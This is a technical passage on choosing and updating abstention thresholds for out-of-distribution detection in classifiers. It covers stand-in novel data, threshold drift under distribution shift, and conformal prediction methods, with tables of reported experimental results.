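The easiest stand-ins to obtain are familiar examples that the classifier gets wrong. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) run the classifier on labelled held-out images, treat the misclassified ones as novel, and choose the threshold that best separates them from the rest. This requires no retraining or generated data.

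They tried it with the softmax score and with a score of their own, an extra network output c between 0 and 1. Training replaces the network's prediction with a mixture of c parts its own prediction and 1 − c parts the correct answer, and adds a penalty of −log c to the loss. The network therefore minimizes its loss by keeping c high except on inputs that it is likely to get wrong.

The table gives detection errors for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs from three other collections as the novel inputs.

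| Network | Score | Best threshold for the novel images | Threshold from misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Softmax | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| DenseNet | Learned | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| WideResNet | Softmax | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| WideResNet | Learned | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| VGG13 | Softmax | 11.7% | 12.3% |
| VGG13 | Learned | 9.1% | 10.8% |

The error rises by 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points. On DenseNet, this is enough to make the learned score worse than softmax.

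The threshold from misclassified images was stricter than the best one in every test, so DeVries and Taylor call the method conservative. A stricter threshold rejects more familiar inputs but can't accept more novel ones. Detection error is the average of these two error rates, so its 1.8-point rise means the false rejection rate rose by at least 3.6 points.

The method is conservative only if novel inputs tend to score lower than the classifier's mistakes. That was true for these photographs, but it may not be true for a novel input that closely resembles one familiar class, such as the concert tuba mislabelled as a French horn. Accurate classifiers also make few mistakes to use as stand-ins. These networks are wrong on 3% to 5% of CIFAR-10 test images, so 1,000 held-out images would yield only 30 to 50 stand-ins.

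### Leaving out known classes

Another option is to pretend that a known class is novel. *The Extreme Value Machine* (2015) recommends choosing a rejection threshold by "cross-class validation", which leaves out some of the training classes in each round. Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez (2023), in *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection*, leave out one class at a time:

1. Train a network on all the classes but one.
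2. Find the threshold that best balances accuracy on the remaining classes against detection of the missing one.
3. Repeat for every class and average the thresholds.

Raw scores from different networks may not be comparable, so the method measures each threshold as the number of standard deviations, η, below a class's mean score. SHELS, the detector it builds on, fixes η at 1.

One experiment used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and treated five randomly chosen digits as familiar and the other five as novel. The network received the novel digits one at a time and learned each before receiving the next. The table compares the averaged threshold with a "cheating" one chosen using the novel digit itself.

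| Familiar digits | Averaged η | Cheating η | Novel inputs missed with averaged η | Novel inputs missed with cheating η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| 6 | 1.56 | 1.17 | 32.2% | 14.5% |
| 7 | 1.36 | 0.59 | 60.7% | 33.8% |

The close match in the first row is partly due to the experiment's design. The familiar digits were a random half of the ten, so the first novel digit was one more draw from the same pool. The match disappears in later rows as the network learns more digits, even though the method has by then averaged in the threshold that would have been best for each earlier novel digit.

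Averaging also sets the threshold for a typical class. If the next novel class is a random draw from the same pool as the familiar ones, and retraining makes no difference to the scores, an average threshold will be too low for roughly half of novel classes. The strictest of K thresholds would be too low for about one in K + 1, or one in six with five classes. Collecting more images of the same five classes doesn't lower these rates, because each class is only one example of novelty. In the skin clinic, the random-draw assumption fails because the 26 common conditions were chosen for being common.

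A designer can check the whole procedure by holding out classes at two levels. *Subject-Level Unknown-Identity Identification from Leap Motion Controller 2 Hand Landmarks* (2026) does this for a system that recognises people by their hands. The paper sets one person aside completely, chooses a threshold by temporarily withholding others, and applies that threshold unchanged to the first person. This fairly tests whether the threshold transfers to another person from the same group of volunteers.

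### Tuning the score on held-out classes

Many detectors have settings that must be chosen before the threshold, such as the cap that ReAct places on a network's internal activations before computing the score. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues choose such settings using only the training data. They repeatedly leave out a random group of classes and retrain the network, then pick the settings that best separate the left-out classes from the rest, on average across the retrained networks. They then use those settings with the original network.

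Their measure of separation is AUROC, so the method improves the score but doesn't produce a threshold for abstaining.

Mondal and colleagues also tuned several leading detectors on different novel datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark and tested them on the same data. The choice of tuning data changed the missed-novelty rate at a 95% answer rate enough to alter the detectors' ranking.

Their results with stand-ins show a similar effect. The table gives AUROC for a CIFAR-10 network when the novel images come from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes. Adversarial images are familiar images with small changes that increase the classifier's error.

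| Tuned on | ReAct | ASH | Nearest neighbour | PLF | VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 85.8% | 74.2% | 89.6% | 82.5% | 71.8% |
| Adversarial images | 85.5% | 77.0% | 89.6% | 84.7% | 85.7% |
| Held-out classes | 86.4% | 76.8% | 89.6% | 85.6% | 86.2% |

VRA comes last of the five detectors when tuned on noise and second when tuned on adversarial images. It has three settings, PLF has seven, and the others have one each. A detector with more settings can fit the quirks of its stand-ins more closely. The nearest-neighbour detector's only setting is which neighbour to measure the distance to, and changing it made almost no difference here.

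Held-out classes did best in most of the CIFAR tests, but the ImageNet results were mixed. With one ImageNet network, tuning ASH on random noise gave the best results on all five novel datasets.

Held-out classes can also be worse than real novel data for tuning. On ImageNet, tuning PLF on them instead of OpenOOD's tuning set raised AUROC from 76.8% to 78.1% for near novel images but lowered it from 95.3% to 91.9% for far ones, possibly because held-out classes come from the same collection as the familiar ones and so resemble near novel images. This resemblance doesn't explain everything, since on CIFAR-10 PLF's AUROC fell by about three points for near images and two for far ones.

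The method also needs a lot of compute. It used 50 extra networks for CIFAR-10 and 30 for ImageNet, and Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that the compute required could be a problem for large language models.

### Synthetic outliers

Generating stand-ins avoids most of this retraining. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) creates them by blending the model's internal features for at most 100 familiar images and adding noise. Its score is the largest logit minus the average of the next few, and the stand-ins are used to choose how many to average. For the logits (4, 2, 1), the score is 2 if the average includes only the second logit and 2.5 if it includes the second and third.

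Generated outliers are often too easy to detect to help set a threshold. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a space launcher, created three synthetic fault classes by transforming existing sensor recordings. The detector caught them at every significance level tried, so they did not help in choosing a level. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that validation results that include synthetic anomalies are usually perfect, while results on unknown anomalies can be poor.

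Subtle stand-ins are more useful than obvious ones. *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection in Data Scarcity* (2026) used synthetic defects to pick a detector for each type of product, then measured how far the chosen detector's AUROC fell below that of the best available one. The shortfall was 0.016 with mild defects, 0.024 with moderate ones, and 0.025 with severe ones. Using the single best detector for every product gave a shortfall of 0.029.

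Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, directly control how hard their synthetic outliers are to detect. They start at the centre of a class in the network's feature space and move in a direction in which familiar examples vary little. They stop at a random distance between the 95th and 99th percentiles for the class's calibration examples, so the outliers are unusual but not absurd.

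They use these outliers to train the network, not to set the threshold. Using them to set a threshold on the same distance would add nothing to the percentile rule, because a threshold at the 95% distance rejects every outlier by construction, along with about 5% of familiar inputs.

Training on the outliers helped much more with unfamiliar dog breeds than with unfamiliar eye diseases. With the threshold set so that the model answered on 95% of familiar images, training reduced the share of unfamiliar images that the model answered instead of abstaining from 80% to 0% for dog breeds, but only from 81.5% to 73% for eye diseases.

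Karzanov and Detyniecki then tried to add a guarantee by computing a conformal p-value for each class from a separate calibration set. The system abstains when the largest p-value is below the chosen level. The results were mixed, and on dog breeds two of the three versions had an AUROC of 50%, no better than guessing.

They suspect that the calibration sets for each class were too small. The system abstains only when the p-value for every class is low, so a single class with too few calibration examples to produce a low p-value would make it answer everything. But small calibration sets don't explain the third version's AUROC of 2.4%. They produce ties, which pull AUROC towards 50%, whereas 2.4% means that novel dogs nearly always scored as more familiar than familiar ones.

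### A direct test on factory defects

*FLASH* (Das, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well thresholds transfer from synthetic anomalies to real ones. The familiar inputs are photographs of flawless products, and the novel inputs are photographs of defective ones. FLASH uses an image generator to create a few defects, then pastes them onto other flawless photographs. It needs no real defects, but it relies on outside knowledge from the generator and from a list of plausible defects for each product.

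Each detector stayed fixed, and only the defects used to set its threshold changed. Perlin makes synthetic defects by pasting textures in random patches, and AnoStyler makes them by altering parts of an image to match a text description. The table shows results for the detector PatchCore, averaged over eight products. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are defective) and recall (the share of defective items that are flagged).

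| Defects used to set the threshold | F1 for whole images | F1 for individual pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 82.5% | 26.1% |
| FLASH | 74.6% | 18.1% |
| Perlin | 67.5% | 14.9% |
| AnoStyler | 43.0% | 16.1% |

The real defects used to set the threshold were also the test defects, so the first row is a best case.

FLASH's image results look better than they are. Its F1 is 73.17% on fabric and 88.24% on sheet metal with all five detectors tested. F1 would repeat exactly like this if the thresholds flagged every image, because it would then depend only on the share of test images that are defective. If 60% are defective, for example, flagging everything gives an F1 of 75%. FLASH's thresholds therefore probably rejected every flawless product in these categories. AnoStyler's thresholds often had the opposite problem and let defects through. On rice, PatchCore's F1 was 11.4%, which means it missed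 roughly nine in ten defects.

### Combining stand-ins with the percentile rule

The percentile rule guarantees a limit on false rejections but gives no estimate of missed novelty. Stand-ins give an estimate of missed novelty, but it is only as good as their resemblance to real novel inputs. A designer can use both:

1. Use stand-ins to choose the score and its settings.
2. Train the final network on all the familiar classes.
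3. Compute the percentile threshold from fresh calibration examples.
4. Measure how many stand-ins the system answers at that threshold.

The limit on false rejections still holds because the calibration examples played no part in the earlier choices. The designer can also use stand-ins to choose the false rejection rate. If raising it from 5% to 8% would catch many more stand-ins, the designer may decide the extra referrals are worthwhile. The designer should decide this before looking at the calibration scores.

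None of this guarantees a limit on how many real novel inputs the system will answer. Suppose it answers 50 of 1,000 stand-ins. The binomial bound gives 95% confidence that it would answer at most 6.3% of further stand-ins made in the same way. Testing more stand-ins would tighten that bound, but it wouldn't make the stand-ins more like real novel inputs. Real novel inputs could still have confidence scores as high as those of the familiar inputs that the system answers, and it would then answer them all.

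A bad result on stand-ins is more informative than a good one. If a skin classifier trained without eczema confidently gives most eczema cases another diagnosis, we have good reason to expect the same with some rare conditions. If it abstained on every eczema case, that would be much weaker evidence about how it handles the other 199 conditions.

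## How a fixed threshold drifts when familiar inputs change

The percentile rule limits false rejections only while familiar inputs resemble the calibration examples. Suppose a skin clinic replaces its cameras. Its patients still have the 26 conditions that the classifier was trained to recognize, but their photographs may now get lower confidence scores. If they do, the fixed threshold will reject more of them. The new false rejection rate is the share of these photographs that score below the threshold.

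The table shows how several changes affect the false rejection rate in the bell-curve example, where the threshold stays at 1.36.

| Change in familiar scores | Mean | Standard deviation | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 5.0% |
| Every score rises by 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Every score falls by 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 12.6% |
| Every score falls by 1 | 2 | 1 | 26.0% |
| Scores spread out | 3 | 1.5 | 13.6% |

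In the last row, the average score is the same as before, so someone who tracked only the average would miss the change. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports this kind of widening for detectors built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Adding corrupted and redrawn images of familiar classes made the scores for those classes vary more and brought some closer to the scores of novel images.

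### A limit on the drift

Two curves can show the share of familiar inputs that score below each value, one for the old inputs and one for the new. Their heights at the threshold are the old and new false rejection rates, so the rate can't change by more than the largest vertical gap between the curves, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.

When every score in the example falls by 0.5, the largest gap between the curves is 19.7 percentage points, at a score of 2.75. The false rejection rate therefore can't exceed 24.7%. It reaches only 12.6%, because the curves are closer together in the tail, where the threshold is.

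This limit applies to the threshold in use, so a clinic that is 90% confident that its old rate was at most 5% can be equally confident that its new rate is at most 5% plus the gap. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) proves a matching result for average guarantees. If the scores are independent and continuous, and the calibration scores share one distribution, the average false rejection rate exceeds its target by at most the same gap. The paper states this for conformal prediction, which uses the ranking argument behind conformal p-values to build sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. Leaving the right answer out of a set corresponds to rejecting a familiar input.

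A change in the inputs affects a fixed threshold's false rejection rate only if it changes the distribution of scores. Correia and Louizos (2025) explain in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that any kind of shift affects a conformal guarantee through this distribution. For example, a new camera might stamp the date on every photograph. The new photographs would be easy to tell from the old ones, but the false rejection rate would stay the same if the classifier ignored the date.

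Correia and Louizos also average the change over all possible target levels, which is useful when no single level matters most. In the example, the average change is 13.8 points, compared with 7.6 points at the 5% level, so the average would overstate the drift of a 5% threshold.

A designer can't measure the gap before seeing new familiar inputs. With a sample of them, counting how many score below the threshold is more precise than measuring the gap. Two samples of 1,000 inputs from the same distribution will show a gap of more than 6 percentage points about 5% of the time, whereas a 5% rejection rate measured on 1,000 inputs has a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. The bound is more useful for turning an assumption about how far scores might move into a limit on false rejections.

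### Conformal prediction without exchangeability

Calibration examples can also come from different distributions, for example because a clinic collected them over five years, or depend on one another because some patients appear several times. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound that allows for both. The bound uses the sequence made up of the n calibration scores and the new score. For each calibration score, it measures the total variation distance between the joint distributions of this sequence before and after that score is swapped with the new one. The average false rejection rate exceeds its target by at most the sum of these distances divided by n + 1.

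If the data are exchangeable, swapping two scores doesn't change the distribution, so the bound on the excess is zero. The excess can also be small when the data are far from exchangeable. For example, in a noisy series with a slow downward trend, a swap of two scores may be hard to notice, even though shuffling all of them would erase the trend.

This generality makes the bound looser. For independent scores, each swap contributes at most 2d − d², where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of that calibration score and the new score. When every score falls by 0.5, d is 0.197, and the bound on the rise in the false rejection rate is about 36 points. The bound from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 19.7 points, and the actual rise is 7.6. Total variation can also be large when the scores barely change. If a software update rounds scores to two decimal places, the total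 variation distance between rounded and unrounded scores is 1, the maximum, even though the two curves are nearly the same.

Barber and colleagues also let the designer give each calibration example a fixed weight between 0 and 1, so that recent examples count for more. The bound then gives more weight to the distances for recent examples, and the usual guarantee still holds if the data are exchangeable. However, weighting reduces the effective size of the calibration set. If weights fall by 1% with each step back in time, 1,000 examples count as about 99, and if they fall by 10%, as only 9. In the second case, the lowest possible p-value is 1/10, so a system with a 5% target never abstains.

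On Australian electricity-use data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. But Barber and colleagues point out that without further assumptions, no one can know in advance whether a change in the data will make coverage too high or too low.

### When some classes become more common

Under label shift, inputs within each class stay the same, so each class keeps its own false rejection rate. The overall rate is the average of these class rates, weighted by how common each class is:

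overall false rejection rate = Σ (share of class k) × (false rejection rate of class k).

Suppose a single threshold rejects 1% of inputs from one class and 9% from another. If the classes are equally common, the overall rejection rate is 5%. If the mix changes to 20/80, the rate becomes 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 9% = 7.4%. With an 80/20 mix, it is 2.6%. Label shift, a change only in the class mix, cannot push the overall rate above the highest class rate, here 9%.

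A simpler limit doesn't require knowing the class rates. If no class becomes more than B times as common among familiar inputs, the overall rate can't grow by more than a factor of B. In the example, the second class grows from 50% to 80%, so B is 1.6 and the rate can't exceed 8%.

Guarrera and colleagues measured how much false rejection rates vary between classes. They compared a single threshold with *class-wise thresholds*, which set a separate threshold for each predicted class. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across classes, with the maximum logit as the score and a 5% target.

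| Familiar images | Classes | Single threshold | Class-wise thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.5% to 8.8% | 5.0% to 5.1% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 0% to 24.1% | 5.0% to 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0% to 16.2% | 5.0% to 6.1% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0% to 27.1% | 5.1% to 10.0% |

Some detectors trained on the logits did much worse. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around familiar examples, rejected 99.2% of the images in one class of traffic sign with a single threshold.

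Chance explains part of the spread in rates across ImageNet classes. If the rates were measured on the standard validation set, with about 50 images per class, they would have a standard deviation of about 3 points even if every true rate were 5%. The observed standard deviation was 4.8 points. On CIFAR-10, with about 1,000 test images per class, most of the spread reflects real differences between classes.

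The class-wise results look better than they would on new data. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation across classes is only 0.03 points, but chance alone would make it about 0.7 points in a test on 1,000 new images per class. Guarrera and colleagues therefore probably computed the thresholds and the rejection rates on the same images.

They also simulated label shift on CIFAR-10 by drawing random pairs of class mixes, one for setting a single threshold and one for testing it. The false rejection rate typically changed by about one percentage point, and it varied more when the mixes were further apart. Even an increase this small would add 1,000 false rejections per 100,000 familiar inputs. An attacker could cause more by sending many inputs from a class that the system often rejects, and the operators might respond by making the detector less sensitive.

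### What class-wise thresholds repair

To set class-wise thresholds, the designer sorts the calibration examples by predicted class and applies the percentile rule to each group. For each new input, the system uses the threshold for the predicted class. In the two-class example, both rates become 5%, so the overall rate stays at 5% whatever the mix.

This is exact only if the classifier is always right. Suppose it predicts eczema for 1,000 calibration examples, of which 900 are eczema and 100 are psoriasis. The eczema threshold rejects 27 of the eczema cases (3%) and 23 of the psoriasis cases (23%), or 5% overall. If psoriasis becomes four times as common, the examples predicted as eczema will include 400 psoriasis cases for every 900 eczema cases, and the threshold will reject 9.2% of them.

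Each class also needs enough calibration examples. Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold is hard to set for a class with very few. If 1,000 examples were spread evenly over the 26 skin conditions, each condition would have about 38. The conformal rule would then use each condition's lowest score as its threshold and reject only 2.6% on average. With fewer than 19 examples of a condition, the system would never abstain when it predicted that condition.

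Even with 100 examples per class, chance alone makes the realised rates vary almost as much as they did with a single threshold on CIFAR-10. The overall rate still rises if a class whose threshold gives a high rate by chance becomes more common. Small classes may therefore do better with a shared threshold, at least until they have more examples.

Class-wise thresholds can also let through more novel inputs. A class whose familiar images score low gets a low threshold, so novel images that the model assigns to that class can pass more easily. With the maximum logit as the score, class-wise thresholds raised the missed-novelty rate, averaged over many novel datasets, from 39% to 42% on CIFAR-10 and from 57% to 65% on ImageNet, but lowered it from 73% to 71% on CIFAR-100. Guarrera and colleagues call the trade-off slight, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet.

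### When familiar classes look different

Covariate shift can cause much larger changes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) measured them in *ImageNet-OOD*, which separates the effect of a new class from that of a new appearance. Their set of new classes contains 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. The images come from the larger collection that supplied ImageNet, so they look like ordinary ImageNet photographs. The team spent 26 hours choosing distinct classes by hand and removing mislabelled images.

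For each score, they found the threshold at which a ResNet-50 classifier rejects 75% of these novel images, then counted how many correctly classified images of familiar classes the same threshold rejects. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions, and ImageNet-R contains cartoons, sculptures, origami and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

| Score | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
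|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

These thresholds depend on images of new classes, but each is fixed across its row, so the row shows how far false rejections drift. Only images the classifier got right are counted here, so each rejection discards a correct answer. ViM and the nearest-neighbour score reject corrupted images of familiar classes more often than images of new classes.

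The softmax score drifts less than the maximum logit, energy and ViM scores. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of an ostrich that the classifier recognised with almost 100% confidence. The photograph's softmax, energy and ViM scores were all higher than those of at least 99% of the novel images. When they zoomed in on the ostrich, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, and the softmax score was still higher than those of 95.3% of the novel images. That percentage fell to 83.7% for energy and 61.6% for ViM.

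One reason may be that the softmax score changes little when the largest logit is far above the others. For the logits (12, 4, 3), the softmax score is 0.9995 and the energy score is 12.0. If every logit shrinks by a quarter, the softmax score falls only to 0.996, while the energy score falls to 9.0.

Lowering the threshold would recover some correct answers but also let in more novel images. Averaged over 13 classifiers, the energy score has an AUROC of 79.9% for separating ordinary ImageNet photographs from photographs of unknown classes. This falls to 38.9% when the familiar set is ImageNet-R, which includes cartoons and sculptures of known classes. A random ImageNet-R image therefore usually scores lower than a random photograph of an unknown class. The softmax score has a higher AUROC on ImageNet-R, 48.0%, but this is still no better than guessing.

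The direction of drift depends on the corruption and, to some extent, on the network's design. When Yang and colleagues tested detectors on untrained networks with random weights, the detectors tended to score blurry images as novel and noisy ones as familiar. Training can change this behaviour, but a designer can't assume that every kind of damage to an image will lower its score.

### Measurements on newer models

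Liang and colleagues tested two methods for adapting CLIP to ImageNet with one labelled image per class. CoOp learns the wording of the text prompts that describe the classes, and ID-Like adds prompts meant to match novel images. Both methods used a threshold at which the model answers on 95% of ordinary ImageNet images, so their results are closer to what a designer would get by setting the threshold on familiar data.

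The team treated images with a changed appearance as novel and counted answering them as an error. A designer who wants the system to answer them can read the same results as false rejection rates. The table adds ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-A, which contains unmodified photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong.

| Images | Rejected with CoOp | Rejected with ID-Like |
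|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 5% | 5% |
| ImageNet-R (familiar classes) | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (familiar classes) | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| ImageNet-A (familiar classes) | 22.3% | 54.3% |
| ImageNet-OOD (new classes) | 17.8% | 16.8% |

False rejections rise from 5% to at least 14.5% on every set. CoOp rejects renditions of familiar classes slightly more often than photographs of new classes, and ID-Like rejects ImageNet-A photographs more than three times as often as photographs of new classes. These figures include images that the model would have classified wrongly, so some of the rejections are useful. The figures can't be compared directly with the ResNet-50 results, which count only correct answers and use a different threshold.

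Other evidence suggests that drift depends on which part of a network the score comes from. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) maps the internal features of a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, in two dimensions. Corrupted images largely overlapped with ordinary ones in the final layer but formed separate clusters in earlier layers, especially the fourth and seventh. A score based only on the final layer may therefore drift less under corruption than one that combines several layers, although these maps don't measure rejection rates.

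Low drift alone would not make a score useful. With an energy threshold at which the same transformer answered 95% of familiar images, it also answered 90.5% of novel ones, averaged over eight datasets. Karmacharya and colleagues' score, which combines several layers, reduced the share of novel images answered to 26.4%. They designed it to flag changes in appearance as well as new classes, so anyone who wants the system to answer blurry photographs of known classes would have to check how many it rejects.

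### Errors can rise while the answer rate stays the same

Selective error can change even when the false rejection rate doesn't. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) treats the two as separate quantities under covariate shift. Let η(x) be the probability of an error on input x, and let S(x) be 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. Then

answer rate = E[S(x)], and selective error = E[η(x)S(x)] / E[S(x)],

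where both averages are over the new inputs. Under covariate shift, η(x) stays the same for each input, but the mix of inputs changes. The answer rate doesn't depend on η(x), so it can stay constant while the system receives more inputs that it answers wrongly.

Suppose 90% of a clinic's photographs come from its own camera and 10% from patients' phones, and the system is less accurate on phone photographs but no less confident. Later, half come from phones.

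| | Clinic camera | Phones | Overall before | Overall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Selective error | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 11% |

The false rejection rate is 5% throughout, so an alarm based only on the share of abstentions would never go off. Class-wise thresholds can produce the same situation under label shift, because they give every class the same false rejection rate but the error rate can differ between classes.

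*Certify or Refuse* limits the shift by assuming that no kind of input becomes more than B times as common. Wrong answers can then become at most B times as common. In the example, phone photographs become five times as common, so if the answer rate stays the same, selective error can't exceed 5 × 3.8% = 19%. This limit holds only if every kind of new input already appears in the calibration data, so it doesn't cover a camera that the clinic has never used.

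Experiments confirm that confidence scores can become worse at identifying wrong answers. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested image classifiers on five levels of corruption and on tissue images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. It compared each classifier with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy but ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. As the shift grew, real classifiers fell further below this ideal. Their errors therefore rose both because they were less accurate overall and because abstaining removed fewer of their mistakes.

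The drift is even clearer when models predict numbers. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods that give a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. On ordinary test data, the conformal methods achieved at least 94.6% on all seven datasets. On harder cases, such as concrete older than any specimen in the training data, the eleven methods that never abstain still answered every time, but their ranges contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average.

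The twelfth method can abstain, and did so on 85% of the inputs in these harder cases. On most datasets, the few ranges it still gave were about as reliable as intended. On the concrete dataset, however, only 67% of them contained the true strength, so a high abstention rate doesn't guarantee that the remaining answers are right.

The relationship between inputs and correct answers can also change. If dermatologists redefined a condition so that some photographs needed a different diagnosis, the confidence scores and the answer rate would stay the same, because the model computes the scores only from the photographs, which would not have changed. But the system would now be wrong whenever it gave one of those photographs the old diagnosis. Detecting this kind of change requires new examples with correct labels.

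## Updating the threshold after deployment

The operator of a deployed system can use new inputs to replace an outdated threshold. These inputs usually arrive without labels, so the operator doesn't know which ones are novel or which of the system's answers were right. The guarantees for an updated threshold depend on how much of this information the operator can obtain.

### When every new input is familiar

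If the clinic with the new cameras knows that all its patients still have familiar conditions, it can control false rejections by applying the percentile rule to the new photographs. In the bell-curve example, if every score falls by 0.5, the 5th percentile moves from 1.36 to 0.86, and lowering the threshold to match brings the false rejection rate from 12.6% back to 5%.

Selective error is harder to control, because only the old photographs are labeled. Under covariate shift those labels stay correct, so the designer can keep the old examples and weight each one by how much more or less common such inputs have become. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into *weighted conformal prediction*.

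The weight w(x) is the density of x among the new inputs divided by its density among the old ones. Applied to confidence scores, the method gives a weighted conformal p-value:

p(x) = [w(x) + total weight of calibration examples scoring at or below s(x)] / [w(x) + total weight of all calibration examples].

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. With correct weights, abstaining when p(x) is at most α again keeps the average false rejection rate at or below α.

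In the clinic whose share of phone photographs grew from 10% to 50%, each old phone photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each old clinic photograph gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. Applying these weights to the old data changes the estimated selective error from 3.8% to 11%, which is the correct new value. But 1,000 examples with these weights carry less information than 1,000 equally weighted ones. A common approximation for the effective number of examples is (Σw)² / Σw², which is 360 here.

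Weighting does not protect against new kinds of input. In this example the calibration weights add up to 1,000, so any input with a weight above about 53 has a p-value above 5%, and the system answers it whatever its score. An input of a kind that never occurred among the old inputs has an infinite weight, and the guarantee does not cover it.

The weights are rarely known, so Tibshirani and colleagues estimate them by training a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If it gives x a probability p̂ of being new, then p̂/(1 − p̂) is proportional to w(x), and the unknown constant cancels in the formula. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with ranges meant to contain the true noise level 90% of the time. After an artificial covariate shift, ordinary conformal ranges contained it 82.2% of the time. The true weights raised this to 90.8%, and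 estimated weights to 91.0%. Estimation was easy in this test because there were only five input variables, compared with thousands of pixels in a photograph, and because one of the two classifiers they tried could match the form of the shift exactly.

A calibration-conditional guarantee needs more care, because a few large weights can dominate. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the weight is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 everywhere else. A bound that scales with the largest weight is as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller, whereas the approximation above would shrink the set by less than a quarter.

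Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, avoid estimating densities. They work with conformal sets of classes, which should contain the correct class 90% of the time. On ImageNet-Sketch, one type of set did so only 64% of the time and two others only 38%. Their method uses the softmax scores of new, unlabelled images to choose a stricter target for the old, labelled ones:

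1. Find the score below which a share α of the new inputs fall.
2. Find the share β of old inputs below that same score.
3. Recalibrate on the old labelled examples with an error target of β instead of α.

If every score in the bell-curve example falls by 0.5 and α is 5%, then β is 1.6%. The method also computes a second estimate from the upper end of the scores and uses the smaller of the two. On several shifted versions of ImageNet, the method removed much of the shortfall, and in some cases nearly all of it.

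The method works when confidence and accuracy fall together. In the clinic example, phone photographs lower accuracy but not confidence, so β would equal α and the threshold would stay the same. Yilmaz and Heckel acknowledge that no method can guarantee coverage from unlabelled inputs in general. Their proof covers a two-class model in which one misleading feature becomes more or less correlated with the label, and it holds as the number of examples approaches infinity.

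### When labels arrive later

Sometimes the truth comes out by itself. A forecaster learns tomorrow what the market did today. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use each outcome to adjust the level at which the system operates:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate, αₜ is the level used at step t, γ is a step size, and errₜ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. They define an error as a prediction set that leaves out the true value. For an abstaining classifier, it can be the rejection of an input that later proves familiar.

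Suppose the target is 5% and γ is 0.005. Each false rejection lowers the level by 0.475 percentage points, which lowers the threshold. Each familiar input that the system answers raises the level by 0.025 points. These changes balance when the system rejects one familiar input in 20.

The proof is short. If the level falls below 0, the system rejects nothing, so no further error can push it down. If it rises above 1, the system rejects everything, and each error brings it back. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. After T steps, it has moved by exactly γ × (Tα − number of errors), so the average error rate differs from α by at most

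(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

Here the bound is 191/T, where T is the number of inputs, or 19 percentage points after 1,000 inputs and 1.9 points after 10,000. It needs no assumption about the data, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs. But it applies only to the average rejection rate over time. Rejecting every familiar input for one month and none for the next 19 months would meet a 5% target if the same number arrived each month.

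A larger γ reacts faster but makes the level fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 with a 90% coverage target. When they predicted the volatility of 12 stocks, the adaptive method's coverage stayed near the target for all of them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed level failed. They also predicted county vote totals in the 2020 US election, with counties reporting from east to west. Coverage with a fixed level dropped sharply when the count moved to a new time zone, while adaptive coverage stayed at about 90%.

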